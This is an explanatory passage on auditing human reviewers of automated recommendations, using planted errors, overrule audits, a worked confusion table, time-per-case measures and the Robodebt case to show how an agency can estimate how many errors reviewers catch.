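An agency can test its reviewers by adding files with deliberately wrong recommendations to their normal work, recording how many they catch, and removing the files before they affect anyone. It also needs comparable files with recommendations known to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

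Planting more errors lets the agency estimate more precisely what share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%. Planted errors also let the agency quickly tell reviewers whether they were right. Such feedback, combined with payment, reduced over-reliance in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

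The agency should also record how often reviewers overrule the system and how often they are right to do so. Suppose they overrule 500 of 10,000 recommendations. Independent assessors, who see neither the recommendation nor the reviewer's decision, examine 100 of these cases and find that the reviewer was right in 70. This suggests that reviewers corrected about 350 errors and wrongly overruled about 150 correct recommendations.

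These figures don't include the errors that reviewers accepted. To estimate them, the assessors could examine a random 400 of the 9,500 accepted recommendations. If 8 are wrong, about 190 errors got through. The agency then has a complete picture:

| | Recommendation was wrong | Recommendation was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overruled it | 350 | 150 |
| Reviewer accepted it | 190 | 9,310 |

Reviewers caught 65% of the errors and rejected 1.6% of the correct recommendations, which raised accuracy from 94.6% to 96.6%. The assessors found only 8 errors among the accepted cases, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to almost 80%. The agency could use the same method to compare designs, for example by having a random half of its reviewers decide before they see the recommendation.

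The time reviewers spend on each case shows how much work the review takes and whether a proper check was possible. If reading the evidence takes two minutes and reviewers spend 20 seconds on a file, they can't be checking it properly. A long time is weaker evidence of a proper check, because someone can leave a file open while doing other work. If reviewers in the example spend six minutes on each case, the 10,000 reviews take 1,000 hours and produce a net gain of 200 correct decisions, or one for every five hours of work. The agency can then judge whether reviewers would do more good by spending those hours on the types of case where the system is most often wrong.

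All of these measurements depend on the assessors knowing the right answer. If they apply the same faulty rule as the software, they will approve its mistakes. An auditor who checked Robodebt's debts by averaging annual pay again would have found nearly all of them correct. Assessors therefore need to check the original evidence, such as payslips for each fortnight, even if they can do so for only a few hundred cases.
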